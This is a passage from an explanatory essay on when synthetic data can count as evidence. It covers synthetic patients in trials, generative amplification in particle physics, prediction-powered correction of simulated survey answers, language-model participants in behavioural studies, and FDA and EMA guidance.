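Some medical researchers have proposed adding synthetic patients to clinical trials that failed to recruit enough real ones. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) object in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that the standard tests lose their guarantees when the analysis includes such patients. By the calculation above, if a drug does nothing and each arm of the trial gets one synthetic patient per real patient, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to that arm, a test designed to give false positives 5%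 of the time will give them about 22% of the time.

El Kababji and colleagues, who made one such proposal, checked whether the added patients brought the estimates closer to known results. Kulynych and colleagues reply that researchers cannot repeat this check in a trial that cannot recruit enough patients, because its true effect is unknown. Estimation is therefore harder to validate than prediction, where a developer who adds synthetic records to a training set can at least test the resulting program on real cases.

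Testing a classifier on synthetic cases is not a substitute for testing it on real ones. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) generated prostate cancer records with generators of different depths and trained a classifier on each set. When they tested each classifier on more records from the same generator, those trained on the deeper generators' output looked much better. On real patients, the classifiers all did about equally well, and worse than the synthetic tests had suggested.

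They recommend training the generator several times from different random starting points, publishing a synthetic set from each, and averaging the predictions of classifiers trained on the separate sets. With 20 sets, the averaged predictions were almost as good as those of a classifier trained on the real data. Disagreement between the sets also reveals some of the generator's error, which can't be seen in a single set. But the generators all learned from the same real sample, so their disagreement may not show how far that sample was from the population. Multiple imputation, an older statistical method, does account for this. As Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe it, the data holder draws new generator settings for each release from the range that the real data support. In the blood pressure example, the means of the releases would then differ by about as much as the means of different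 samples of 100 patients.

### How a generator can add information

The data processing inequality limits what a model can learn from D alone. An outside signal, such as a compiler that rejects faulty programs, raises this limit by the information it adds about X beyond D. Li and colleagues call a process with such a signal "information-open". Without one, a model that trains repeatedly on its own output can at best keep the information it has. They saw an example of this in a language model that judged whether texts met unstated requirements. When they repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts, it grew stricter until it rejected nearly everything, although the texts stayed the same.

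Assumptions built into the generator can also add information. The best evidence comes from particle physics, where simulating collisions at the Large Hadron Collider takes so much computing that physicists train a generator on a modest number of simulated events and use it to produce the rest. They call the hoped-for gain in information amplification. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) defines the amplification factor as the equivalent sample size divided by the number of training events. The equivalent sample size is the number of true events that would describe the true distribution as accurately as unlimited output from the generator.

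Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, trained a generator on 100 values from a known distribution with two peaks. They divided the range into 10, 20 or 50 intervals of equal true probability and measured how well the generator reproduced the share of values in each. A sample of 10,000 generated values was as accurate as 150 to 500 values drawn from the true distribution, depending on the number of intervals. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the first 100 generated events were as informative as the 100 training events, the next 900 together added only as much information as another 100 training events would have, and generating more did not help.

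The extra information came from the generator's built-in preference for smooth curves. The true distribution was smooth, so filling the gaps between the 100 points with a smooth curve brought the generator closer to it. Butter and colleagues also fitted the correct formula, with five unknown numbers, to the same 100 values. This stronger assumption helped more, making the fit as accurate as a sample of 300 to nearly 1,000 true values.

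Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, acknowledge that amplification is impossible in standard frequentist statistics without additional assumptions, and give an example in which almost all the precision comes from the assumption. The data are 1,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst knows everything about the distribution except its mean, and wants to estimate the share of values between 0 and 0.5. The true share is 19%. Counting the values in that range gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Estimating the mean and calculating the share from the fitted curve gives a standard error of 0.15 points, which counting would need 70,000 values to match.

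The result's accuracy depends on the assumption. If the real values were all +1 or −1, as in the earlier example, the fitted curve would put about 19% of values between 0 and 0.5, where there are no real ones. More data would not correct the error.

This is consistent with the Fisher-information result, because an analyst who trusts the bell curve can calculate the share directly from the estimated mean, so a synthetic sample adds nothing to what the assumption already gave. Synthetic samples are more useful when the knowledge is hard to write as a formula. Dale and colleagues give the example of developers who rotate training photographs to teach an image recogniser that orientation doesn't matter.

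The date generator shows how an assumption can help or harm an estimate. Suppose someone fits it to a register of n births, spread evenly over a non-leap year, to estimate the share of births on 14 March. Counting uses only the births on that date. The generator multiplies the share of births in March by the share on the 14th of any month, and each of these is estimated from many more births. Its estimate is as stable as one from counting in a register 8.7 times as large.

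The generator assumes that month and day are independent, which makes 14 March slightly too likely, and this bias does not shrink as the register grows. Counting becomes more accurate than the generator on average once the register has about 880,000 births. For 31 January, where the assumption is much further off, this happens at about 2,100 births. For 30 February, counting always gives the correct probability of zero, while the generator gives a positive one. The same generator can therefore be more accurate than counting for one date and less accurate for another.

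Chemists have found a similar limit. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, trained generators on simulations of the fluctuating energy gap between two electronic states of a molecular system. With 0.1 nanoseconds of training data, the generated series gave estimates about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation. The error fell as they generated more series, then stopped falling.

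Finding that point is hard in practice because measuring amplification accurately requires either the true distribution or a large held-out set, and the generator was meant to avoid the need for such a set. Bahl and colleagues instead estimate the generator's error from the spread across many versions of it, each with settings compatible with the training data. In a test with four-dimensional data, this gave an amplification factor of 2.8 when the true one was about 1.3. They warn that the estimate can be too optimistic when the training set is small. Diefenbacher and colleagues also point out that retraining a network many times cannot reliably reveal a flaw that every version shares.

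### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

If the assumptions are uncertain, researchers can use a small real sample to measure how wrong the generator is. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults would answer yes to a question. A language model answers for 10,000 simulated adults, and 62% of the answers are yes. If these answers were treated as real, the standard error of that estimate would be only 0.5 percentage points.

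The researcher also asks 400 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and has the model answer for each of them using the same background details. For these 400 people, 61% of the simulated answers are yes, compared with 54% of the real ones. The simulation is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

The uncertainty of the correction depends on how often the simulation and the person disagree. If they disagree in a share d of cases, then

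standard error² = (d − 0.07²)/400 + (0.62 × 0.38)/10,000

The first term is the uncertainty in the 7-point correction, and the second is the much smaller uncertainty from the simulated answers. If d is 25%, the standard error is 2.5 points, the same as for the 400 real answers alone, so the simulation does not reduce the error. If d is 10%, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, which would take about 950 real answers without the simulation.

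This approach is known as prediction-powered inference. A later version adjusts how much the simulation counts, using a weight λ:

estimate = 54 − λ × (61 − 62)

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulation. The best weight depends on how closely the simulated answers follow the real ones, and the researcher can estimate it from the 400 pairs. If the simulated and real answers disagree in 25% of cases, the best weight is about 0.49 and the estimate is 54.5%.

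| Method | Standard error if 25% disagree | Standard error if 10% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 400 real answers alone | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Full correction | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Weighted correction | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

Both versions allow the simulation to be inaccurate, but they assume that the 400 people represent the population, that the simulated adults have the same mix of backgrounds, and that the model did not learn from these people's answers. If the 400 were all students, the result would be an estimate for students.

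The correction also applies only to the quantity that the researcher measured. Suppose the simulation is 20 points too high for people over 70 and 5 points too high for everyone else. If about 13% of the population is over 70, the average error is about 7 points, and subtracting it corrects the overall estimate. But subtracting 7 points from the simulated figure for the over-70s still leaves it 13 points too high.

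### Simulated people in behavioural research

Most researchers who use simulated participants do not make such a correction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts statistical calibration, as in the example above, with heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a language model's answers resemble people's in one study and then rely on the model alone in related ones.

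In the largest test that Hullman and colleagues describe, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would be no evidence of a real effect, because it would appear about as often without one. The share of reproduced effects also fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

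Published experiments may also be in a model's training data, so reproducing their results may show only that the model memorized them. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one of those studies tested the models on new scenarios.

Hullman and colleagues draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues to say when simulated answers can simply replace human ones. The model must not have learned from the scenarios in question, and its errors must not change the averages that define the quantity of interest. An accurate model can still fail the second condition. Suppose a model's guesses about charitable donations are $2 too high for supporters of one party and $2 too low for supporters of another. With equal numbers of each, the average donation is right, but the difference between the parties is wrong by $4. In one simulation that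 Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

To show that the second condition holds, a researcher would have to collect the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore conclude that the heuristic approach cannot support a study meant to confirm a hypothesis. They see more promise in using simulations before a study, to find confusing instructions or choose which designs to test on people. Even there, small effects are a problem. Across four simulated experiments, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

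Calibration is sounder, but its gains have been small so far. One project combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones and reached the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another used 100 human answers in each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict people better. Still, people often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can fully predict that.

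Hullman and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the correction reliably may already have enough to settle the question without it. Calibration is most attractive when each human answer is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research.

### Can generated data be evidence?

In Offenhuber's view, synthetic data refer to nothing and so cannot be evidence, but they can still be trusted on the basis of how well a model trained on them performs. For example, if a vision system fails to recognise people in hats, its developers can paint hats onto the training photographs and see whether the system improves. The quality of the pictures then depends on how well they serve that purpose, and they need not be accurate records of anyone.

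This describes training data well but the survey example less well. The 55% estimate does describe the world, because it relies on answers from 400 real people. The 10,000 simulated answers are like readings from a biased instrument that has been checked against a better one. No single simulated answer is evidence of what anyone thinks, but the whole set can make the estimate more precise.

In *Hallucination, Reliability, and the Role of Generative AI in Science* (2025), the philosopher Charles Rathkopf looks for reliability in the research procedure. He separates harmless errors from "corrosive" ones, which are seriously misleading and hard to anticipate, and argues that scientists can neutralise corrosive errors by building theory into a model's training and screening its output for errors. This is persuasive for his two examples, the protein-structure model AlphaFold and the weather model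 GenCast, but both work in fields with plenty of independent checks. Laboratories can determine a protein's structure by experiment, and forecasts can be compared with the actual weather a few days later. Simulated survey responses have no such check unless somebody asks real people.

Kulynych and colleagues take a position between these two. They use the term "epistemic limbo" because a pattern in a synthetic dataset may reflect one in the real data, but the user usually has no way to know. The data holder could test some analyses on both datasets before sharing the synthetic one. But if the holder knew exactly which analyses the user would run, it could publish the results instead.

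Synthetic data cannot be accurate for every possible analysis and also keep the original records private. Someone who knows the exact number of diabetics in a group of patients, and the number in the same group without one particular patient, knows whether that patient has diabetes. A synthetic dataset that reproduces enough statistics accurately therefore reveals the original records, even if every record in it is artificial.

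Kulynych and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can support valid findings when the data holder decides in advance which analyses the data must support and uses a method that guarantees accurate results for them. Their main example is the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau released artificial records that preserve a chosen set of population statistics, with a formal guarantee of privacy. Researchers have criticised the method, but users know which results they can rely on. General-purpose generators such as diffusion models usually come with no guarantee of accuracy for particular analyses.

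### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from the specific question that a model is supposed to help answer. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI output that companies submit as support for a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It sets out seven steps:

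1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can go home instead of staying under observation for a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high on both counts. In another, a model checks how full a drug's vials are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the decision relies less on the model. The survey estimate likewise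 relies less on the simulation once 400 people have also answered.

By this reasoning, counting synthetic patients as real ones in a trial's main analysis would carry a high risk, because the estimated effect of the drug would depend directly on them. The European Medicines Agency has accepted a safer way to use predicted patients. In 2022 it issued a positive opinion on PROCOVA, a method in which a model trained on past trials predicts how each real participant would do without the new treatment, and the statistical analysis adjusts for that prediction. Every patient in the comparison is real and randomly assigned, so a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it in a large trial. Kulynych and colleagues count PROCOVA among the methods with valid guarantees.

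The assumptions behind a simulation also matter to regulators. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computer modelling for medical devices covers models based on physical laws or known mechanisms, but not purely data-driven ones. Cofone and colleagues recommend that policymakers judge all synthetic data by the assumptions used to produce them. They distinguish data that alter real records, for instance to protect privacy, from data that extend a real collection and data simulated almost entirely from background knowledge. The main question for the first kind is which properties of the original records are preserved, while for the other two it is whether the assumptions used to generate the new data are sound.
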